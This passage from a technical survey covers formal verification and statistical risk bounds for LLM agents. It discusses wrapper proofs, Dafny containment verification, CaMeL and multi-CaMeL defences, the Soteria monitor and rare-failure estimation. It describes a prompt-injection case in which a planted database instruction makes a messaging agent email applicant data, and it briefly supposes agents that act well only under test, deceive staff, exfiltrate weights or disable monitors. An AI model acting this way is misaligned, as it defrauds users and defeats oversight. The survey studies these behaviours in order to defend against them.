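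A bound that allows for every possible correlation becomes loose over long runs. If an agent merges 100 files and each is sensitive with probability 0.01, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 1, compared with 0.63 if the files are independent. The monitor would then block every attempt to send the result, unless the engineer can justify stronger assumptions about how the files are related. The method also needs a rule for how each command passes on sensitive data, which is hard to provide for an agent that writes its own scripts.

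The most serious restriction is that Solko-Breslin and colleagues let an attacker influence the agent's instructions and data, but assume that this does not affect how often the detectors and the redaction tool fail. They suggest this assumption could be justified if such tools receive input only from trusted sources or are robust to manipulation, but the paper does not test either condition. An engineer would measure the failure rates on a representative set of files, and those rates may not hold for a file chosen by an attacker. If an attacker can make the redaction fail every time, its failure probability in the file example rises from 0.1 to 1, and the worst-case leak probability rises from 0.3 to 1. A monitor that still used 0.1 would report a leak risk of 30%, even though its calculation was correct for the numbers it received.

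## Proofs that hold whatever a language model outputs

A guarantee that relies on a failure rate no longer holds if an attacker can change that rate. A proof that assumes nothing about how the language model behaves avoids this weakness. *Havoc semantics* makes such a proof possible by treating the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of its declared type. The verifier has to prove that the ordinary code around the model produces only permitted effects for every value the procedure could return.

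### Proving the refund limit

Suppose the shop's language model can return four types of action: LookUp, Ask(text), HandOver and Pay(*a*), where *a* is any whole number of euros, even a negative one. The following ten-line program, or *wrapper*, handles one refund request and applies the refund monitor's test in line 7.

```
 1  paid = 0
 2  approved = false
 3  repeat:
 4      if staff_approved(): approved = true
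 5      action = language_model()        # may return any action
 6      if action is Pay(a):
 7          if a > 0 and (paid + a <= 100 or approved):
 8              paid = paid + a
 9              bank_pay(a)
10      else: carry_out(action)
```

The proof assumes that staff_approved() returns true only if staff have recorded an approval, that bank_pay(a) pays out *a* euros or nothing, and that carry_out never moves money. Let *spent* be the money that has actually left the bank for this request. The proof shows that the following *invariant* holds at the start and after every pass through the loop:

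*spent* ≤ *paid*, and either *paid* ≤ 100 or *approved* is true.

At the start both totals are zero, so the invariant holds. Now assume that it holds before some pass. Line 4 can only change *approved* from false to true, which can't break the invariant. Line 5 returns an action, and there are three cases:

- The action is not a payment. Line 10 then changes neither total.
- The action is a payment that fails the test in line 7. Nothing changes.
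- The action is a payment that passes the test. Line 8 adds *a* to *paid*, and the test ensures that the new total is at most 100 or that *approved* is true. Line 9 adds at most *a* to *spent*, which therefore stays at or below *paid*.

By induction, the invariant holds after any number of passes. If *spent* exceeds 100, then so does *paid*, and *approved* must be true, as the refund rule requires.

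The order of lines 8 and 9 matters if the wrapper keeps its totals on disk. If the power fails between the two lines, the recorded total will be higher than what the shop has paid, which is harmless. If the lines were reversed, a crash between them could make the shop pay twice, as described earlier.

The proof assumes nothing about the language model except the type of its output, so it holds even for a softmax policy. Sampling and training don't affect the proof because they only change how likely each action is, and the three cases cover every action. The proof also holds for a model that acts to defraud the shop, because the model must still return an action and the proof places no condition on how the model chooses it.

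But the proof depends heavily on the list of actions. If the shop added Run(text), which executes any command on its server, the assumption that carry_out never moves money would probably be false. Moon and Varshney warn that a general-purpose action like this limits the guarantee to whatever the action itself can't do, so a designer who wants a strong guarantee should give the agent only a few narrow actions.

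### Containment verification

An agent framework is the software that connects a language model to its tools. Real frameworks are longer than ten lines and keep more records, so Moon and Varshney first prove that the rules hold for a small abstract model of the framework, then prove that the real program does nothing the abstract model can't do. They call this method *containment verification*.

In both systems, an action *a* takes the system from state *s* to state *s*′ and produces a *boundary event* *e*, which records the step's effect on the outside world. A rejected action produces an event that records no effect. The rule set is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that every step must satisfy.

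For the shop, the small model might store one total and one approval flag, while the program stores a list of payments with dates and bank references. Two states *match* if the total equals the sum of the list and the approvals agree. Two events match if they move the same amount of money. The theorem then has four conditions:

1. Every step of the small model obeys its rules, for every sequence of actions.
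2. The two starting states match.
3. Whenever the program takes a step from a matching state under an action *a*, the small model can take a step under the same *a* that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
4. If the small model's step obeys its rules, the program's matching step obeys the program's rules.

If these conditions hold, every step of the program obeys the rules, whatever supplies the actions. Any run of the program starts in a state that matches the small model's starting state. From there, condition 3 gives a matching step of the small model for each program step in turn, and these steps form a run with exactly the same actions. Every step of that run is safe by condition 1, so by condition 4 every step of the program's run obeys the rules.

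Most of the work goes into proving condition 3, which is also where bugs show up. For example, when the retry after a timeout pays 60 euros twice, the program's list adds up to 120, but the small model can only reach 60 with a single Pay(60). No matching step exists, so the proof fails.

Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and applied it to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. Their version allows four types of action and enforces three rules: the agent reads files only in its workspace folder, calls only tools on a list, and stops after a set number of steps. To their knowledge, nobody had verified an agent framework by deductive proof before. Dafny translates the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney fed the Python program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

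These rules leave gaps. The published lemma tests whether a file's path starts with the path of the workspace. The path /work/../secrets starts with /work but leads out of it, so the rule confines the agent only if other code resolves such paths first. The rule on tools restricts which tools the agent calls, but not the arguments it passes to them. A shop that put payments on the list of allowed tools would also have to add a rule for its 100-euro limit and prove that the rule holds.

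Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs. Dafny rejects a wrong proof, but it accepts a correct proof of an empty specification. "Every recorded tool call is on the list", for example, is true of any program that never records a tool call. As a precaution, the language model that writes the safety rules doesn't see the program's code, so it can't simply describe what the code already does. Each specification must also pass three checks:

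- Dafny accepts it as well-formed within 30 seconds.
- The proof fails once its main content is gone. If an emptied proof still succeeded, the specification would demand nothing.
- The proof fails once a language model has inserted a plausible error.

Moon and Varshney ran the process on two example agents, both with the code hidden and with it visible. Every specification passed the checks and every final proof succeeded. Verifying one path through an agent took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and a complete run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

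The checks nevertheless missed a rule that applied to nothing. The second agent reads documents from an approved list, but the template for the rules had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the code was hidden, the language model recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule on tools covered it. When the code was visible, the model left the list of tool calls empty, so the rule was true but restricted nothing. Moon and Varshney conclude that the process also needs to check that each rule applies to something the agent can do.

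This guarantee requires *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the verified interface, just as the refund monitor had to receive every payment call. The theorem doesn't cover effects that bypass the interface through a forgotten network connection or a flaw in the operating system. The proof also doesn't cover the parser that turns the model's text into an action, but the guarantee only requires the parser to return a valid action. If the parser misread 8 euros as 80, the shop would pay the wrong amount, but the limit would still hold.

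### Restricting data as well as actions

The refund wrapper permits the agent to ask customers questions, so the agent can send one customer's address to another. Whether a message does harm often depends on where its contents came from. *Information-flow control* tracks this by attaching labels to data. As *SPA* (2026) explains, a *confidentiality* label records how sensitive a piece of data is, and an *integrity* label records how far to trust it. Sensitive data must not reach people without permission to see it, and untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted input.

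A value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions. If the customer and the staff may read an order record, and the courier and the staff may read a delivery note, only the staff may read a text that combines the two. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that nobody can yet tell which inputs shaped a language model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. After an agent reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and the checks block every action that needs trusted input.

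Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, avoids this by using two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and checks rules before every tool call. If an employee asks for a summary of complaint 17 to go to a colleague called Dana, the program might be:

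```
text    = read_complaint(17)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", text)
send_email("Dana", summary)
```

An attacker might have written "forward all orders to me" in the complaint. The summary could repeat that sentence, but the program contains no call that forwards orders. Under this guarantee, called *control-flow integrity*, untrusted data may decide which branch runs, but it can't add a tool call. The guarantee doesn't protect the values in the calls. If the program looked up Dana's address in the complaint, the attacker could supply a different one, and only a rule against untrusted recipients would stop the email.

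CaMeL's guarantee holds whatever the quarantined model returns, but it depends on what the privileged model writes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted in designs of this kind. A malicious privileged model could write a program that emails all orders to an outsider. Under Nikolaou and colleagues' labelling, the outsider's address would count as trusted because it is a constant in the program. A rule that doesn't depend on labels, such as the 100-euro limit, would still hold.

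These restrictions reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when something unexpected turns up, as an ordinary agent can.

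Peters-Gill and colleagues used no rules on data, and such rules would have blocked more tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues did use them when they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. By their counts, CaMeL completed 49 tasks, failed 22 because the program didn't do what the user wanted, and blocked 26. They did no run without CaMeL for comparison, but blocking more than a quarter of harmless tasks is a serious drawback. *APPA* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by letting the agent recover when a check fails, instead of ending the run. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The tasks were different, so these figures can't show whether *APPA* does better than CaMeL.

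The labels also have to be right. In its tests, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targets it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company that deploys an agent doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### When one agent instructs another

A system can lose control-flow integrity even if each of its agents has it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three CaMeL agents: one that coordinated the work, one that read a database of job applicants, and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the same data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging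 agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity if its agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of values, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in 949 trials per model and design.

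| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the equipment tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than the argument behind the design. With 949 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, and the benchmark's attacks don't work on GPT-5.5 even without protection.

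The interpreter's labels can miss a dependence that arises from a branch the program does *not* take, and these trials may not have tested this gap. Suppose a program sets a refund limit to 1,000 euros, then lowers it to 100 if the customer's letter mentions an ordinary account. An attacker who leaves out that phrase keeps the limit at 1,000, and the interpreter may still label the number as trusted because the program never assigned an untrusted value to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter inherits this problem from CaMeL. Their proof assumes that the labels are complete, so it holds for the design but not for the current code.

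### Verified plans with a monitor

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, a verifier can inspect it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite-state model and use a model checker to test rules about whole runs, such as "the agent isolates a computer only after a human has approved it". If a rule fails, the privileged model receives a trace of the violation and rewrites the plan. Their system rejected all seven deliberately unsafe plans, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They deliberately chose most of the rules to be ones CaMeL cannot express, so the comparison shows that their system can check more kinds of rules, not that it is more reliable.

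*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) combines verified plans with a runtime monitor. A language model translates a company's written rules into logical formulas, which people then correct. Under one airline formula, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking it and finding that the passenger hasn't flown yet. For each task, the agent writes a plan with branches, and Dafny tries to prove that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it obeys the formulas. If a proof fails, the agent has up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

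The agent may still depart from the plan, or start with a plan that Dafny could only partly verify. The monitor therefore checks every tool call against the formulas and blocks any that would violate one. After a block, the agent uses the plan to find another way to finish the task.

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The table shows results for two of the models. "Clean" means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

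| Tasks and model | No protection, completed | No protection, clean | Soteria, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

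No run with Soteria broke any formula. Among the other combinations of model and protection, some of which used AgentSpec, the best kept 93% of runs free of violations. He and colleagues conclude that agents can be made safe without completing fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception on the file tasks, completing 30.2% of them without protection and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria still scores higher on these tasks, but only because the comparison counts a task as failed if the agent broke a rule.

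The advantage in clean completions is also less certain than it appears in the main results, which come from a single run of each task. In a repeat with five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks and only three repair attempts, Soteria reached 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. There were again no violations.

Most of the safety comes from the monitor. On the airline tasks, verifying the plan reduced GPT-5.4-mini's violations only from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor brought them to zero. This is expected because the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The result therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas match the company's written rules. He and colleagues found and corrected wrong or missing formulas while auditing the results.

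Some of the formulas require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that can only block calls cannot enforce this, just as it cannot enforce the accounts entry that must follow every payment. Verifying the plan does help, because it shows that every successful path includes the second step.

Formalising the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the cost per task from about 3 to 13 cents for GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the file tasks, which need only one plan, both models cost less to run with Soteria than without protection.

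### What permitted actions can still do

Under havoc semantics, the shop can prove a rule only if the wrapper can check it from the action and the recorded state. The shop can't prove, for example, that the agent never misleads a customer when it uses the action Ask(text), because the model may return any text and nobody has a program that recognises every misleading sentence. Moon and Varshney therefore leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside the scope of their method. The shop could restrict the agent to 20 letters that a lawyer has checked, but the agent might still send the wrong one, and the shop would lose much of what it wanted a language model for.

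Permitted payments can also add up. The wrapper allows 100 euros per request, so 10,000 requests could total a million euros. A limit on the daily total would prevent this, and the same induction would prove that the limit holds, but somebody has to think of adding it.

Researchers disagree about whether such proofs address the main risk. Moon and Varshney argue that they do so directly. In their view, the gravest things an agent could do are copying a model's weights to an outside server, making irreversible payments, destroying data and disabling the systems that monitor it, and all of these require an action at the interface. If the interface has no such action, the agent can't do these things through it, however capable it is or carefully it has planned. They add that the assumptions behind training and monitoring methods become harder to check as models improve, but checking that a program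 matches its specification does not become harder.

Defenders of these proofs concede that the guarantee is empty for an agent with an unrestricted command line. A critic can reply that it therefore offers little for agents that write software or operate computers, which are useful because they can do so many things. Permitted text can also cause harm elsewhere. For example, an agent might write to an employee with a convincing but false reason to approve a refund of 10,000 euros. If the employee records the approval, the wrapper pays the refund and the invariant still holds. A more capable model can't break the theorem, but it may be more persuasive, so it could cause more of the harm that the theorem doesn't rule out.

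The critic's argument is stronger for some agents than for others. A refund agent could do most of its damage through payments, which a program can recognise and add up. The proof therefore removes the worst outcomes, and requiring a second approval for large sums would make the persuaded employee less dangerous. An agent that writes software uses the same action to save a repair and to save a hidden flaw, so a rule on that action can't separate them and the main risk remains. Moon and Varshney recommend combining their proofs with sandboxing and with methods that examine the model, including statistical bounds on what it writes.

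## Bounding how often a model fails

The shop can't prove that its agent never misleads a customer, but staff can judge a sample of the agent's replies. The number of misleading replies gives an upper limit on how often the agent fails, provided the sampled requests resemble those the agent will receive in use.

### Counting failures in sampled runs

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% if *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, a tester can therefore claim that *p* is at most 3/*n*, and a tester who always reasons this way will make a false claim at most 5% of the time. The exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

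After 2,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.15%, which still allows an average of 15 failures per 10,000 requests. Meeting the shop's earlier target of one failure in a million requests would take about three million clean runs. That many runs may be feasible when checking for overpayments, which a program can detect, but not for misleading replies, which staff have to read.

If *k* of the *n* runs fail, the *Clopper-Pearson bound* is the number *u* that solves

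Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) · *u*ⁱ · (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. The left side is the probability of *k* or fewer failures if each run fails with probability *u*. Any larger failure probability would make so few failures even less likely.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 2,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
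| 0 | 0.15% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.24% | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.31% | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 0.85% | 17.0 million |

The shop has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs until the bound looks good enough, its claims will be false more than 5% of the time. If it repairs the agent after a failure, it has a new agent and must start counting again.

The method also gives a lower bound on *p*, but this is zero if no run fails. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute both bounds and allow each a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the upper bound after *n* runs without a failure to about 3.7/*n*. In one of their tests, 1,000 generated tokens were enough for only about a dozen responses. None was harmful, so the bounds were 0 and 26%.

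### When the sample does not represent real use

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and drawn in the same way as the requests in use. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 old messages 3,000 times each and sees no failure in three million runs. If one message in 500 always makes the agent fail, the chance that the 1,000 messages include none of these is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. In that case, the shop would report a bound of one in a million for an agent that fails on one request in 500. Repeated runs help measure how often the agent fails on those 1,000 messages, but the number of different messages limits what the shop can conclude about new ones.

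Attackers break the second condition, because they choose messages that the test did not contain. Even ordinary rewording can greatly change how likely a model is to fail, so a bound for one wording is little guide to the failure rate for another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another language model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

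The conditions of use can also change without an attacker. The shop might get a new version of the model, edit the agent's instructions or raise the temperature. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model with the same prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 but four at 1.0.

The failure rate is harder to bound for a model that acts differently under test. If the agent behaves well whenever a message looks like part of a test, it will pass three million tests whether it fails on one real request in ten or never, so more tests of the same kind can't help. The shop could instead sample real requests, for example during a small trial with customers. This removes the difference between test and use for that period, but attackers may change their methods afterwards.

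Finally, a human or automated judge has to recognise the failures. If the judge misses half of them, the bound on detected failures is half as high as it should be, and the judge's errors may be correlated, as with the redaction tool described earlier.

### Searching the tree of responses

Sampling generates every response from the beginning, even if it has produced the same one before. But a program with access to the model's token probabilities can add them up instead of estimating them. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this for one fixed message at a time. Their verifier needs a checker, which is a deterministic program that decides whether a complete response obeys a rule. All possible responses form a tree, with one branch for each next token, and the search proceeds as follows:

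1. Begin with the empty response, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
2. Take the unresolved sequence with the highest probability.
3. If it is a complete response, run the checker on it. Otherwise, run the model once and replace the sequence with all its one-token extensions.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the computing budget runs out.

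In the following illustration, a customer asks about a refund, which the agent must not promise. Each phrase counts as one token, and each number is the total probability of reaching that point.

```
START                                 1.00
+-- "Approved."                       0.30    violates
+-- "We"                              0.65
|     +-- "will check."               0.60    satisfies
|     +-- all other continuations     0.05    unexplored
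+-- all other openings                0.05    unexplored
```

The search has run the model twice and the checker twice. Responses that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 0.6, those that violate it 0.3, and unexplored ones 0.1. The agent therefore obeys the rule with probability at least 0.6, rising to 0.7 if every unexplored response satisfies it. The probability of a violation is between 0.3 and 0.4.

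An engineer can stop the search at any time and still have a correct interval, with no 5% chance of error. Extending a sequence divides its probability among the extensions, so the probabilities at the ends of the branches always add up to 1. The 0.6 comes only from responses that obey the rule, and the 0.3 only from responses that break it. Exploring the remaining 0.1 can increase either figure but reduce neither.

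Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no search of this kind can reach the tolerance with fewer runs of the model than theirs. Every such search must extend each unfinished sequence whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and theirs extends only those. To save memory, their program drops very unlikely tokens, but it counts the dropped probability as unexplored, so the bounds remain sound.

The current version of *BEAVER* reports experiments on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 300 prompts per task, all with added instructions meant to make it misbehave. A prompt counts as *risky* if the search proves that the probability of a violation is above 10%, and as *safe* if it proves that the probability is at most 10%. The table gives totals across the five models, and its last column compares the search with a verifier based on sampling.

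| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Risky prompts, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | About equal |
| Writing insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times as many |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times as many |

The search also ran the models less often, by a factor of 13 on email addresses, 1.5 on code and 4.4 on toxic text. The factor of 7.6 comes from a comparison with a sampling verifier that adds up the exact probabilities of the different responses it draws, rather than calculating a Clopper-Pearson bound. Like the search, it can therefore only give conclusions that are certain. An ordinary statistical test would often have been enough to reach a conclusion. The budget of 2,500 model runs allows at least 78 responses of 32 tokens, and if 30 of those were toxic, the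 Clopper-Pearson method would place the probability of toxic text well above 10% with far more than 95% confidence. The experiment shows that the search is the better way to get bounds that hold with certainty, but it doesn't show that sampling would have missed these risks.

The certainty of the bounds also depends on the model's token probabilities. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a verification with the same settings, between 3 and 6 of 300 prompts changed category because the server's token probabilities varied slightly. Because of this numerical variation, described at the beginning, the bounds hold only for one set of computed probabilities.

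### Why long responses leave so much unexplored

Each extra token spreads the probability over more responses. Suppose the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step. The most likely response of 32 tokens then has a probability of 3.4%, and the most likely one of 500 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻²³. With a tolerance of 0.001, the setting for code and toxic text, the search would discard even the most likely response after about 65 tokens.

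Lowering the tolerance reduces the unexplored probability slowly. For the 4-billion-parameter model on toxic text, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the average unexplored probability from 0.27 to 0.18, but increased the average number of model runs per prompt from 82 to about 4,070.

Safety is harder to prove than risk. "No toxic text" is a safety property, so the search can stop as soon as a response breaks the rule and count the whole branch, but a harmless beginning can still turn into a violation. Refusals show the difficulty, because a model can word a refusal in so many ways that each version is very unlikely. Wadhwa and colleagues tested the search on 301 cases in which a reasoning model's written reasoning had ended in a decision to refuse, and it could certify the answer as safe in only one.

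To prove that an overpayment has a probability of at most one in a million, the shop would have to reduce the total probability of unexplored answers to one in a million or less. With free text, that total stays far higher. If the agent has to start each answer with one of three tokens for "pay", "ask" or "hand over", a single run of the model gives the exact probability of each. But these probabilities may change with the next message.

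Wadhwa and colleagues combine the search with a Clopper-Pearson interval to draw conclusions about many messages. They draw 300 prompts at random from a fixed collection of attacks and count how many are provably risky. In their introduction, they state with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the attacks are risky for every model and task. Their detailed results support this only for email addresses. The figure is 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text. These are lower limits because undecided prompts count as not risky. A shop that wants reassurance would need to count them as risky instead.

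Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree but look only for harmful responses. Their program prioritizes branches where the model's internal activations resemble those that accompany harmful text, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The sum is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm even if the activations are a poor guide to harm. For the model whose sampled bounds were 0 and 26%, the search gave lower bounds of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Such a bound proves that harm is possible, but no lower bound can show that a model is safe, and here the real probability could be almost anything up to the statistical upper bound of 26%.

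### Making rare failures more common

When failures are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, researchers estimate their probability indirectly. The estimate is not a bound, because it may be too high or too low and the method does not limit the size of the error.

*Importance sampling* draws responses from a model altered to fail more often, then corrects for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of response *x* under the real and the altered model, each harmful response counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful response with probability one in a million and the altered model gives it with probability 0.1. A sample of 500 from the altered model contains about 50 such responses. Each counts as 0.00001 of a failure, so the average over the sample is about one in a million, which matches the response's probability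 under the real model.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. They report that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce similar estimates. Their ordinary samples also show why tests with one answer per question mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely token. When it answered each question 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

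The estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose there is a second harmful response, which the real model gives once in 10,000 responses and the altered model once in 100,000. About 99.5% of samples of 500 responses from the altered model will not contain it, and their estimates will be about a hundred times too low. The other samples will give estimates that are far too high, which makes the average correct. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the altered model with the original, but they don't prove a limit on the error of any one estimate.

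They also checked accuracy only for probabilities that ordinary sampling can measure. They compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinarily sampled responses per question and left out questions where none was harmful. The agreement supports estimates down to roughly one in 10,000, but gives little support to the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² that they report for one question.

Steering requires access to the model's weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the unaltered model and regularly move computing effort to the partial responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event. In their experiments, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling, but it also yields an estimate.

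### Extrapolating from the riskiest messages

The methods above estimate the risk of a given message, whereas a company also wants to know how bad the worst message will be among many it hasn't seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest messages in a small test. For each test message, they measure the probability *p* that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score,

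ψ = −log(−log *p*).

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of messages that reach it. Extending the line to a fraction of one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 messages.

Suppose the worst of 100 messages has a risk of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of messages grows tenfold. If this trend continues, the worst risk will be 10⁻² for 10,000 messages and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A model that looked safe in the small test would then fail on one attempt in ten when given the worst of the 100,000 messages.

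The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces a straight line here. They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to make forecasts for much larger sets. The table gives the average error as a factor, converted from the logarithmic errors they report. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

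| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst request | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a given risk | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 requests) | 20 | 320 |

For the worst request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error, a factor of 50, covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to release a model.

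Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because this takes little computation. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing the key information, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates and report accurate forecasts for unseen questions. However, they split 7,725 reworded questions at random, so almost every "unseen" question was a new wording of one in the test set. Questions on new subjects would be a harder test.

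Jones and colleagues assume that messages in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they say they did not study adaptive attackers. Even without attackers, ten points can't prove that the line continues. If one message in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that disables the model's safety training, a test of 1,000 messages will probably miss it, and the scores of the other messages may give no hint of it.

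### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the simpler problem of estimating how likely a small language model is to output one particular rare token on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. Their models always chose the most likely token. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token, with extrapolation from the model's internal activations. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

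*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes characteristic errors in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input at all and returns an estimate of zero, the worst possible error in a safety assessment. The activation-based method splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 recordings yield a million artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method makes them uncorrelated, which is weaker, and its estimates for rare events tend to be too high.

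Parulekar and Liu instead divide the rare event into stages. Their program starts with a large set of activations, discards those furthest from producing the token, replaces them with slightly changed copies of the others, and repeats this until some activations produce it. If one in ten survives at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The copies must follow the distribution of real activations, which nobody knows exactly, so the program uses a fitted approximation. In its ideal form, the method gives estimates that are correct on average, but only for the fitted distribution.

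The method was tested on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When errors in both directions counted about equally, it was more accurate than the older activation method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could score better because its estimates were usually too high. Those estimates are still not upper bounds, because any new one could be too low.

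### Blocking an action when a plausible theory predicts harm

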